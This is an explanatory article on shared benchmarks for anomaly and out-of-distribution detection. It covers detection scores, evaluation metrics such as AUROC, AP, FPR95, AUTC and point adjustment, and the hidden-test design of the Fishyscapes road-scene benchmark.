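# Shared benchmarks and challenges for anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

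## What anomaly and out-of-distribution benchmarks test

Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are closely related machine learning tasks. In both, a program has to detect inputs that differ from the ones a model learned from, such as an unfamiliar object in front of a self-driving car, a disease that never appeared in a diagnostic system's training records, or a scratch on a factory part. Research groups compare their separately built detectors on shared benchmarks, which consist of data with known answers, a scoring rule and, in most cases, a public ranking.

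Road scenes give a simple example of the failure that detectors are meant to catch. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave a segmentation network a picture containing a tiger, an animal absent from its training data, and the network labelled it "person" with high confidence. This mistake might do little harm, since a car should stop for either. But if the network labelled a crate "road", the car might drive into it. The label map contains no warning in either case.

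### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

A classifier trained on K classes ends in K numbers, one per class, which researchers call logits. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These K probabilities add up to 1 for any input. If a pixel shows a tiger, the model therefore divides all the probability among road, car, person and the other known classes, leaving none for anything else.

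In principle, a classifier could signal ignorance by splitting its probability evenly across the classes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains that an even split is uncommon because the exponential in the softmax function grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

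Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 6, 1 and 1 and logits of 16, 11 and 11 both give the first class a probability of about 98.7%, because only the differences between logits matter. If familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits overall, the probabilities will not show it.

A network can be given an extra output for "something else", but it then needs training examples of everything else. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) argued in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that the number of such examples is unlimited, which makes retraining on them intractable. Blum and colleagues included a version of this idea among their baselines. As a stand-in for the unknown, they trained a network on an additional class made up of the pixels that annotators had marked "void" in Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes.

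### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs are of the same kind as the model's training data and belong to the same classes. In most of these benchmarks, an OOD input belongs to none of those classes. For example, a photograph of an apple is OOD for a classifier trained only on airplanes, birds, trucks and a few other classes.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one. They call one distribution over input-label pairs OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1, some region holds more than a share δ of the first distribution's probability and an arbitrarily small share of the reference's. Roughly, this means the two distributions hardly overlap. Pictures of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of animals because a picture of a car labelled "car" has probability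 zero there.

In practice, benchmarks use a simpler rule based on labels, under which only a semantic shift makes an image OOD. A semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, such as a new class of object. A covariate shift changes how a known class looks, for example through blur, snow, or a drawing in place of a photograph.

The formal definition and the label rule can give different results. Heavily blurred dogs may well lie where the training distribution has almost no probability, which would make them OOD under the formal definition. Zhang and colleagues still count them as ID because "dog" is a known class. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and that a system that refuses to classify flagged images could reject images it would have classified correctly. A benchmark tests *full-spectrum* detection if it counts covariate-shifted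 images of known classes as ID, so that flagging them is an error.

"Anomaly" is the looser term, covering any input or image region that fits none of the known classes or departs from what someone has defined as normal. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) write that anomaly detection research usually treats normality as a single class. In their example, the industrial inspection dataset MVTec-AD, the detector trains only on defect-free products of one type and must then find defective ones. A rule based on class labels would accept a scratched bottle because it is still a bottle, but the factory needs the scratch detected. Which differences a detector should ignore therefore depends on the task, and a benchmark has to specify them before anyone computes a score.

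### A score and a threshold

Nearly all the detectors in this literature share one form. The detector computes a number S(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold λ:

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

A detector gives each image one score when it works with a classifier, and each pixel one score when it works with a segmentation network. The score usually comes from the outputs or internal features of an existing network, called the base model. Detectors that don't change the base model's training are called post-hoc. Engineers can set the threshold λ without OOD data, commonly at the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

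A detector's score only has to put inputs in the right order, so it need not be a believable probability. The digit classifier gave the noise images above an average confidence of 91%, but Hendrycks and Gimpel could still separate them from real digits with an AUROC of 90% because the real digits tended to receive even higher confidence. (AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher detection score than a random ID input; guessing gives 50%.)

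Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, the *maximum softmax probability*, flags an input when the largest of its K probabilities is low. Liang and colleagues refined it in *ODIN* by dividing the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before applying softmax, and by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift can raise this probability more for ID images than for OOD images.

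The *energy* score restores what softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

and flag inputs with high energy. They showed that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals this energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have low energy and a large top logit, so the two terms pull against each other and the softmax score loses part of the signal. In their example an ordinary image and a house-number photograph that is OOD for the network receive softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies are −11.19 and −7.11, which a threshold can tell apart.

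Other detectors use the features in the layer just before the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class, with one covariance matrix for all classes. The detection score is the *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class, which accounts for how widely the features spread in each direction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its *nearest-neighbour* detector scales feature vectors to unit length and measures the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example.

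*Activation shaping* alters those features and then applies a score such as energy. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed in *ReAct* that OOD images drive a few units of the network to unusually high values, which inflates the logits. ReAct caps the activation of every unit, by default at the 90th percentile of the activations on ID data. A later method, ASH, removes a large portion of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

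*Image resynthesis* is used mainly for segmentation. A generative network redraws the scene from the predicted label map, and differences from the original photograph reveal where the labels were wrong. For example, if a tiger is labeled "person", the redrawn figure will not look like the tiger in the photograph. *Outlier exposure* trains the model to assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes on a set of auxiliary OOD images, with the aim that it will do the same on other kinds of OOD images.

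### What a benchmark has to fix

The paper introducing each of these detectors reported that it outperformed earlier ones, but these results are hard to compare across papers. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 recent papers from the main conferences and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets. Yang and colleagues complained that some papers reported results only on datasets where their methods did well, and that even papers using the same data prepared the images differently.

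The table lists results reported in the detector papers. It uses their definition of FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and the version of ImageNet used here has 1,000 classes.

| What differs | Detector and setting | FPR95 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
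| ID data | Energy, same architecture: CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 35.6% or 71.9% | Sun and colleagues |
| Base model | ODIN, CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet crops: DenseNet or Wide ResNet | 4.3% or 23.4% | Liang and colleagues |
| OOD test data | Energy, CIFAR-10 model: cropped scenes (LSUN) or textures | 8.3% or 52.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| Detector setting | ReAct on ImageNet: cap at the 90th or 65th percentile | 31.4% or 74.6% | Sun and colleagues |

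The detector is nominally the same in every row. A new method that reported 20% could be much better than the old one or worse, depending on which column of another paper's results a reader compared it with. A benchmark therefore prescribes the in-distribution data and the out-of-distribution test data, and it either prescribes the base model or records which one each entry used. Otherwise, readers can mistake the effect of a better network for a better detector.

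Benchmarks must also share a metric, because the choice of metric can change which method ranks first. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the energy score beat the softmax score on FPR95, where lower is better (35.6% against 48.5%), but lost on AUROC (91.0% against 91.9%). The same metric name can also refer to different quantities. Liang and colleagues treat ID images as the positive class, so their FPR95 measures the share of OOD images mistaken for ID. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged as OOD at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images.

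Tuning rules matter because a detector's settings can decide the result, as the ReAct row shows. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and pixel shift separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset. Sun and colleagues chose ReAct's cap using images of random noise. ODIN's procedure assumes access to samples of the OOD data used in the test, so a comparison that mixes the two procedures partly measures differences in that access. A benchmark can rule this out by supplying an OOD validation set whose classes do not appear in the OOD test data.

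Benchmarks also differ in who runs the detector and who can see the test images. Blum and colleagues argued for keeping test images hidden. If the ID data A and the OOD data B are both public, a high score might come from a detector that recognises departures from A in general or from a classifier trained to tell A from B, and the score alone cannot distinguish them. The classifier would fail on unfamiliar objects unlike those in B. They therefore hid most of their test images and asked participants to submit executable programs. The OpenOOD project instead used public datasets, common code and an online leaderboard. This makes results far easier for others to check and extend, but honest tuning then depends more on the participants.

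### From the softmax baseline to OpenOOD

Hendrycks and Gimpel released their baseline in 2016 and published it at a conference in 2017. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". It also set a pattern for testing, in which researchers take a classifier for one existing dataset, use other existing datasets as the OOD data, and report AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. Later groups could copy this pattern with little effort, and each could pick its own datasets.

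In 2019, Blum and colleagues presented Fishyscapes as the first public benchmark for uncertainty estimates in the segmentation of urban driving scenes. It evaluated methods on individual pixels, whereas earlier benchmarks had used whole images. A second road benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, followed in 2021. It used real scenes and also scored methods by the objects they found.

In 2022, Yang and colleagues released the first version of OpenOOD, which brought 35 methods and nine benchmarks for image classifiers into one codebase. Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023. It supported 40 methods, extended the main comparison to ImageNet and added full-spectrum tests. It also fixed a flaw in the first version, whose OOD training and test images had some classes in common.

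## How detectors are scored: images, pixels and objects

A benchmark ranks detectors by reducing thousands or millions of detection scores to a few numbers. Most benchmarks in this field use some combination of AUROC, average precision (AP) and FPR95. These metrics measure different things, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and a poor AP.

### Three metrics on ten scores

Suppose a detector scores six ID and four OOD images, with higher scores for images that look less familiar.

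| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | ID | ID | ID |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags five images. Three of them are OOD, so it catches 3 of the 4 OOD images, a true positive rate (or recall) of 75%. The other two are ID, so it flags 2 of the 6 ID images, a false positive rate of 33%. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are OOD, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. All of these numbers depend on the threshold.

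The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. It is easier to compute as the fraction of pairs, each with one OOD and one ID image, in which the OOD image scores higher. The four OOD and six ID images here form 24 pairs. The OOD images at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all six ID images, the one at 0.70 higher than five and the one at 0.40 higher than four, so AUROC is 21/24, or 87.5%.

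AP is the average of the precisions measured at each OOD image, going down the list from the highest score. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 85.4%. For FPR95, the detector has to catch at least 95% of the OOD images, which here means all four. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.40, where the detector also flags the ID images at 0.80 and 0.60, so FPR95 is 2/6, or 33.3%.

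All three results depend only on the order of the scores. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) states as a theorem that two scoring functions are equivalent for metrics such as AUROC and FPR95 exactly when a strictly increasing function turns one into the other. A benchmark can therefore compare softmax probabilities with energies or distances, even though their scales are quite different. However, the metrics don't show how hard it would be to choose a threshold.

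### Which class counts as positive

The calculations above treat OOD images as the positive class, as Zhang and colleagues do in OpenOOD v1.5. Liang and colleagues treated ID images as positive. Under their definition, the detector has to accept all six ID images in the ten-image list, so its threshold must lie above 0.80. It then also accepts the OOD images at 0.70 and 0.40, and FPR95 becomes 2/4, or 50%. The area under the precision-recall curve changes from 85.4% to 93.1%. AUROC stays at 87.5%, because swapping the classes and reversing the order leaves the same 24 comparisons.

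The difference can be much larger. For example, a test set might have 100 ID and 100 OOD images, with ten odd-looking ID images getting higher anomaly scores than every OOD image and the other 90 getting lower ones. With OOD as the positive class, a detector that catches 95% of the OOD images also flags the ten odd ID images, so FPR95 is 10%. With ID as the positive class, the detector has to accept 95 ID images, including at least five of the odd ones. Every OOD image scores lower than these five, so the detector accepts all the OOD images too, and FPR95 is 100%.

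An engineer running a detector can set the threshold for Liang and colleagues' version with ID data alone, but needs labelled OOD images to set it for the OpenOOD v1.5 version.

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund found that some papers count ID as positive, some count OOD as positive, and others do not specify. They list the first version of OpenOOD among the works that count ID as positive. If that is right, its FPR95 values are not comparable with those from v1.5. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline paper as a precedent for treating OOD as positive, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list it among the ID-positive papers.

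The mismatch has continued since the warning. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, again defines the metric as the share of OOD samples classified as ID. There is less confusion for road scenes because both Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan count anomalous pixels as positive.

### Why rare anomalies make AUROC look good

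Anomalies cover a tiny part of most road images. In RoadObstacle21, the SegmentMeIfYouCan test set of objects lying on the road, obstacles make up about 0.3% of the scored pixels.

Suppose a road image has 1,000,000 pixels, 3,000 of them anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels at a false positive rate of 5%. It correctly flags 2,850 anomalous pixels, but it also flags 49,850 of the 997,000 normal ones. Its precision is 2,850/52,700, or 5.4%, so about 18 of every 19 flagged pixels are normal.

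The AUROC of this detector could still be 99%. If its scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation in both, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where d is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above the normal pixels' mean (a 5% false positive rate) and 1.645 below the anomalous pixels' mean (a 95% true positive rate). The means are therefore 3.29 standard deviations apart, and AUROC is Φ(3.29/√2), or 99%.

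AP reflects the large number of false alarms because it averages precision. For the same two distributions, AP computed numerically is about 64%. Blum and colleagues cited this imbalance as their reason for ranking methods in Fishyscapes by AP rather than by ROC-based metrics. They also report FPR95, because a safety-critical system needs few false alarms even when it catches nearly every anomaly. A third column gives the network's segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes, which shows whether a method improves detection by making the network worse at its main task.

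AP and FPR95 can rank methods in opposite orders. On RoadObstacle21, a method that redraws patches of road and looks for differences has a better AP than image resynthesis, which redraws the whole scene (52.6% against 37.2%), but a much worse FPR95 (47.1% against 4.7%). Most of the obstacle pixels the patch method finds come with few false alarms, but the hardest few per cent score no higher than much of the normal road.

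AP, however, depends on how common anomalies are in the test set. A detector that scores at random gets an AP equal to the share of positives. In RoadAnomaly21, the other SegmentMeIfYouCan test set, anomalies cover about 14% of the scored pixels. The detector described above, with the same two score distributions, would reach an AP of about 96% there instead of 64%. AP values from the two test sets are therefore not comparable, even for the same method.

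Image benchmarks have this problem in a milder form. OpenOOD v1.5 compares 45,000 ImageNet test images with OOD sets of very different sizes, including SSB-hard with 49,000 images and NINCO with 5,879. Random scores would get an AP of 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO, but an AUROC of 50% on both. Zhang and colleagues use AUROC for their main results. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents, pairs every anomalous score with a clean score from the same time step. Since this makes the classes equally large, it recommends AUROC as the main metric and the precision-recall area as a secondary one.

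Another remedy is to score only the part of the ROC curve with few false alarms. The yearly DCASE challenge, whose task is to find faulty machines by their sound, uses a partial AUC that covers false positive rates up to 10% (*Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection*, 2026). In effect, it compares faulty machines only with the tenth of normal recordings that look most suspicious. Since 2022 the official score has been a harmonic mean of three values: the AUC under familiar recording conditions, the AUC under new ones, and the partial AUC over both. Values of 95%, 50% and 55% have an ordinary average of 66.7% but a harmonic mean of 61.6%, so strong results under familiar conditions cannot easily make up for failure under new ones.

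Factory inspection has a similar metric, AUPRO. At each threshold, it averages the share of each true defect region that the detector covers, so a small scratch counts as much as a large dent. The score is the area under the curve of this average against the false positive rate, up to a fixed limit. In *Bounded AUKS*, Zhang and Du (2026) list five recent inspection methods with a pixel AUROC between 98.6% and 99.3% on MVTec-AD. They argue that these values are inflated and hide real failures to outline the defects.

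### Counting objects instead of pixels

Every pixel-level metric, including AP, gives large objects more weight. The anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so the largest counts as much as about 7,200 of the smallest. If a test contained one anomaly of 100,000 pixels and ten of 1,000, a detector that found only the largest would have a pixel recall of 91% but miss ten of the eleven objects.

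Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, therefore score connected regions of anomalous pixels, which they call components. For a true component k, they compute an adjusted intersection over union:

$$\text{sIoU} = \frac{|k \cap P|}{|(k \cup P) \setminus A|}$$

Here P is the union of all predicted components that touch k, and A contains the pixels of all the other true components. Ordinary intersection over union (IoU) uses the same formula but doesn't subtract A.

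The subtraction matters when two objects stand close together. If a single predicted region of 220 pixels covers two crates of 100 pixels each and the 20-pixel gap between them, the ordinary IoU for either crate is 100/220, or 45%. The sIoU removes the other crate's pixels from the denominator and gives 100/120, or 83%. Chan and colleagues argue that a car needs to locate obstacles but doesn't need to count them.

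For a single predicted component p they use the positive predictive value, the share of its pixels that lie on true anomalies:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{|p \cap T|}{|p|}$$

where T is the union of the true components that p touches. The region covering the two crates has a PPV of 200/220, or 91%.

A second threshold τ, separate from the one on pixel scores, turns these values into counts. A true component with an sIoU above τ is a true positive (TP), and any other true component is a false negative (FN). A predicted component with a PPV of τ or less is a false positive (FP). The summary score is

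$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}.$$

RoadAnomaly21 has 262 true components. At τ = 0.25, the most lenient setting, the best method in the paper, a form of outlier exposure, found 177 of them, missed 85 and produced 413 false ones. Its F1 is therefore 354/(354 + 85 + 413), or 41.5%, which matches the paper's results table. The test set has 100 images, so the method produced about four false objects per image.

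At τ = 0.5 the same method misses 115 components and its F1 falls to 35.4%. At τ = 0.75 it misses 163 and the F1 is 24.8%. Chan and colleagues average F1 over the eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, so that a detector gets some credit for roughly locating an object and more for outlining it well. The average for this method is 34.5%, although its pixel-level AP is 85.5%. (The running text of the paper gives a component F1 of 49%, which matches none of the method's F1 values in the tables. It is close to the method's average sIoU on RoadAnomaly21, 49.2%.)

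### A threshold chosen with the test labels

Counting components requires a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, and so a threshold on the pixel scores. By default, Chan and colleagues' software uses the hidden test labels to choose, for each method, the threshold that maximises pixel-level F1 on the test images. Developers of a deployed system must set the threshold without such labels, before the system encounters the objects it should detect.

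The default procedure uses the test labels a second time to set the size below which it deletes predicted components. It discards those under 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and under 50 pixels in RoadObstacle21, sizes that Chan and colleagues chose by looking at the smallest true components. The deletion hardly changes the best method's result on RoadAnomaly21, but on RoadObstacle21 it cuts that method's false components at τ = 0.5 from 758 to 158 and raises its average F1 from 30.3% to 54.2%. Much of the published score on RoadObstacle21 therefore depends on knowing roughly how small the obstacles are.

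Chan and colleagues disclose all this, and their defence is reasonable. They treat every method the same way, and participants may submit their own masks instead. The default pixel threshold was also a fair choice. When they varied it for six methods, the default came within 4.1 percentage points of the best average F1 that any threshold could reach. But this also means that the published scores are close to the best that each method's score maps allow. If a method's ideal threshold varies greatly between roads, its score suffers only from the variation within the test set. Participants who want to choose a threshold without using the test set have little data, since the public validation sets contain only 10 and 30 images, which Chan and colleagues call unrepresentative.

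### Metrics that score the threshold itself

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argued that benchmarks should measure how sensitive a detector is to its threshold. They constructed hypothetical detectors with identical AUROC. Two had an AUROC of 100%, but one left a wide gap between its ID and OOD scores and the other left almost none. An engineer could set the first detector's threshold almost anywhere in the gap, but a slight error in setting the second's would cause many misclassifications.

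Their proposed metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), assumes scores between 0 and 1. It plots the false positive rate and the false negative rate against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2}$$

Lower is better. A detector that gives every ID image 0 and every OOD image 1 gets 0, and an uninformative one gets 0.5.

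AUTC depends only on the mean scores of the ID and OOD images. An ID image with a score of 0.8 is a false alarm at every threshold below 0.8, so it adds 0.8 to the area under the false positive curve before averaging over the ID images. That area is therefore the mean score of the ID images. Similarly, the area under the false negative curve is 1 minus the mean score of the OOD images. In the ten-image example, the means are 0.342 and 0.738, so AUTC is (0.342 + 0.262)/2, or 30.2%.

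AUTC thus depends only on the two means. Dividing all ten scores by ten would leave AUROC, AP and FPR95 unchanged but would raise AUTC to 48.0%, almost the value for guessing. This sensitivity to transformations is a serious problem for energies and distances, which have no natural range from 0 to 1, because the choice of rescaling affects the result. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list it among the metric's limits. They also note that AUTC penalises a detector whose scores are well-calibrated probabilities, and that it gives missed OOD images and false alarms equal weight.

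Means also don't measure spread. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared uncertainty scores on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The score with the largest ratio of OOD mean to ID mean, 1.71, had the lowest AUROC of the three main scores, 0.778. A normalised version had a smaller ratio, 1.62, but a higher AUROC, 0.815, because its scores varied less within each group. AUTC uses the difference between the means instead of their ratio, but it doesn't account for this variation either.

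Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran an experiment on real models that can serve as a test of the metric. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one that used ODIN and one called SNGP, which has an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. The table shows the share of OOD images each missed at a threshold that flags 5% of ID images.

| OOD test set | Detector | AUROC | AUTC (lower is better) | OOD images missed |
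|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ODIN | 99.1% | 33.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet | SNGP | 97.4% | 26.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN | ODIN | 97.9% | 35.2% | 11.4% |
| LSUN | SNGP | 99.1% | 16.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.9% | 40.4% | 50.9% |
| SVHN | SNGP | 99.1% | 18.3% | 5.0% |

AUTC ranks SNGP above ODIN on all three datasets. But on TinyImageNet, SNGP missed more than three times as many images as ODIN, and AUROC correctly ranked ODIN higher. Two models are too few to establish which metric is better, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether better separation leads to more robust detection.

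Their other recommendation, which the same data support more strongly, is to tune one threshold on ID data or on a separate OOD validation set and keep it for all the test sets. Benchmarks usually compute FPR95 separately for each OOD dataset. When OOD is the positive class, this allows a different threshold for each dataset, whereas a deployed detector has only one. With a single threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of TinyImageNet and 50.9% of SVHN, even though SVHN's house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set the threshold on CIFAR-100 images instead, ODIN missed 17.0% of SVHN but rejected 19.6% of the ID images.

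Changes in operating conditions cause the same trouble. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines this for scores that flag wrong car detections from LiDAR, a laser range sensor. If a new condition shifts the scores of correct and wrong detections together, the old threshold accepts a different share of them, though AUROC doesn't change. In the ten-image example, a threshold of 0.35 catches all four OOD images and wrongly flags two of the six ID images. If fog raised every score by 0.2, the same threshold would wrongly flag four. Engineers can correct for such a shift by choosing a new threshold, but no threshold makes up for score distributions that overlap more than before.

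Later work has mostly kept the aim of AUTC and changed the formula. Zhang and Du's AUKS integrates the true positive rate minus the false positive rate over all thresholds. For scores between 0 and 1, this integral is the difference between the means of the two score distributions, which equals 1 − 2 × AUTC, so AUKS would rank any set of detectors exactly as AUTC does. Zhang and Du write, however, that no existing metric directly quantifies the separation between the distributions.

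Their bounded version averages the same difference over a limited range of thresholds. The lower end is the median score of the normal test samples plus a multiple of their median absolute deviation. The upper end comes from a statistical model of the highest normal scores, at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%. Neither end requires labelled anomalies, whereas an earlier metric, F1-EV, sets its upper bound using the best F1 threshold on the test data. Because the range scales with the scores, dividing them all by ten no longer changes the result, although a nonlinear transformation such as squaring still does. Zhang and Du tested the metric on nine inspection models and two datasets.

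### Point adjustment in time series

A scoring rule can seriously mislead researchers, as in anomaly detection on time series such as readings from a water plant's sensors. Anomalies there usually last for many time steps. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any step in an anomalous stretch gets credit for the whole stretch, and an ordinary F1 is then computed from the adjusted predictions. The rationale is that one alarm is enough to send an operator to look.

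In a series of 100,000 steps with ten anomalies of 500 steps each, a detector that flags 1% of all steps at random finds about 50 of the 5,000 anomalous steps and raises about 950 false alarms. Without adjustment, its F1 is 1.7%. But the chance that it flags at least one step in a given anomaly is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, so with adjustment it gets credit for about 4,967 anomalous steps on average. The number of false alarms stays at 950, and its F1 rises to about 91%.

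Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* and showed that random scores could rival published detectors on the field's standard datasets. They proposed adjusting a stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of its steps. With K at 20, the random detector above would need more than 100 flags inside an anomaly where it has about five, so the adjustment would not raise its score. They also recommended comparing new methods with an untrained network, which did about as well as existing detectors without the adjustment.

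*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) presents TSB-AD, a benchmark of more than 1,000 labelled time series from 40 datasets. Its main metric is VUS-PR, the volume under the precision-recall surface. VUS-PR extends each labelled anomaly by a buffer in which the label fades to zero, computes the area under the precision-recall curve, and averages that area over many buffer widths. A detector that responds a few steps early or late therefore gets partial credit, but flagging a single point does not earn credit for the whole anomaly. The metric also needs no threshold, which avoids the common practice of reporting the F1 score at whichever threshold works best on the test data.

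## Fishyscapes: hidden test images and submitted programs

In Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues evaluate uncertainty scores by how well the scores separate anomalous pixels from normal ones, because nobody can label a pixel with the correct amount of uncertainty. As with other OOD benchmarks, public test data would let a participant take a shortcut by training an ordinary classifier on the test's own anomalies.

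If the test pasted sheep and sofas into street scenes, for example, a network trained on sheep and sofas could top the ranking without learning to detect a mattress or a fallen ladder. Blum and colleagues call this overfitting and designed their benchmark to make it difficult.

### From submission to score

Participants receive 30 synthetic and 100 real labelled validation images. They may use these images to choose settings, such as which layer of a network to read, but not to train a model. The objects pasted into the synthetic images differ from those in the test set, and 30 images are too few for a network to learn how the organisers size and place objects.

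Participants then submit their detector as an executable program, which the organisers run on larger, hidden test sets. The organisers keep the program, so they can test it again on data that did not exist when they received it. In 2019 they planned to build a new version of one dataset, FS Web, every three months from pictures recently uploaded to the internet. A program submitted in April would be tested in June on objects that nobody could have included in its training data.

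In their 2021 journal article, Blum and colleagues apply this rule strictly and score a method only on FS Web versions whose object pictures appeared online after the method was submitted. Methods submitted at different times therefore have scores on different versions. The FS Static and FS Lost & Found datasets stay fixed so that readers can compare any two methods. By 2021, participants also had to declare whether they had trained on OOD data, and the organisers checked their answers against the linked publications.

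### The three datasets

| Dataset | Street scenes | Anomalies | Validation images | Test images | Anomalous share of scored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS Static | Cityscapes | Pasted from Pascal VOC | 30 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| FS Web | Cityscapes | Pasted from the internet | Shared with FS Static | New version each time | 2.6% to 2.8% (2019) |
| FS Lost & Found | Other real streets | Real objects on the road | 100 | 275 | 0.3% |

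The objects in FS Static come from Pascal VOC, a public collection of photographs with object outlines. Blum and colleagues use only the twelve classes that do not occur in Cityscapes, including cats, cows, sofas and aeroplanes. They choose sizes and positions at random, but place mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. They also leave out the Cityscapes pixels marked "void", because a rubbish bin or a wheelchair in the background may be close to an anomaly.

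Hiding the finished images does little to stop a participant from training a classifier on Pascal VOC sheep and sofas, since the paper names the classes and their source. Blum and colleagues avoided Pascal VOC when training their own baselines, but only FS Web prevents others from training on the test's objects.

For FS Web, a script searches the internet for recent images with transparent backgrounds, using a list of keywords, and a person removes unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders. The organisers considered photographing and labelling new road scenes several times a year, but this would cost too much. They also considered rendering scenes in 3D, which would give consistent lighting and plausible object positions, but there are far fewer textured 3D models than photographs.

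FS Lost & Found tests whether results on pasted objects carry over to real ones. It reuses images from an older dataset, Lost and Found, which shows hazards placed on roads and recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The older labels covered only the objects and, roughly, the road, so a detector could do well by telling objects from asphalt. Blum and colleagues therefore also labelled the rest of each scene, including buildings, which are harder to tell from an anomaly. They removed sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes contains both, and they took the validation and test images from different places.

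The public release, *Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set* (2019), is a 729-kilobyte file of new labels for images in the older dataset. The 275 test images also come from that dataset, so a participant could in principle have trained on them with the older, coarser labels. The new test labels and the choice of test frames are secret.

### Making pasted objects hard to spot

A pasted object can give itself away without looking unfamiliar. Its outline may be too sharp, or its colours too bright for the predominantly grey Cityscapes images. A detector that responds to such traces would get a high score for noticing image editing. For FS Web, Blum and colleagues therefore process each object in several steps:

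- They soften its edges so that no hard cut-out line remains.
- They shift its brightness towards that of the pixels it covers, and its colours towards those of the whole image.
- They add the radial blur that a moving car's camera produces, and blur that depends on the object's position in the image, as a stand-in for distance.
- They add colour noise and a glow that imitates overexposure.

The June 2019 version introduced the two kinds of blur, the glow and the current colour matching. None of the steps adapts shadows or the direction of the light, which would require 3D models.

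FS Static takes its street scenes from the public Cityscapes validation set, so a submitted program could also cheat by carrying copies of them, subtracting the matching one from each test image and flagging whatever remained. To guard against this, Blum and colleagues add synthetic fog to the background of randomly chosen images, so that subtraction leaves differences all over the scene. The trick might still work on the images without fog.

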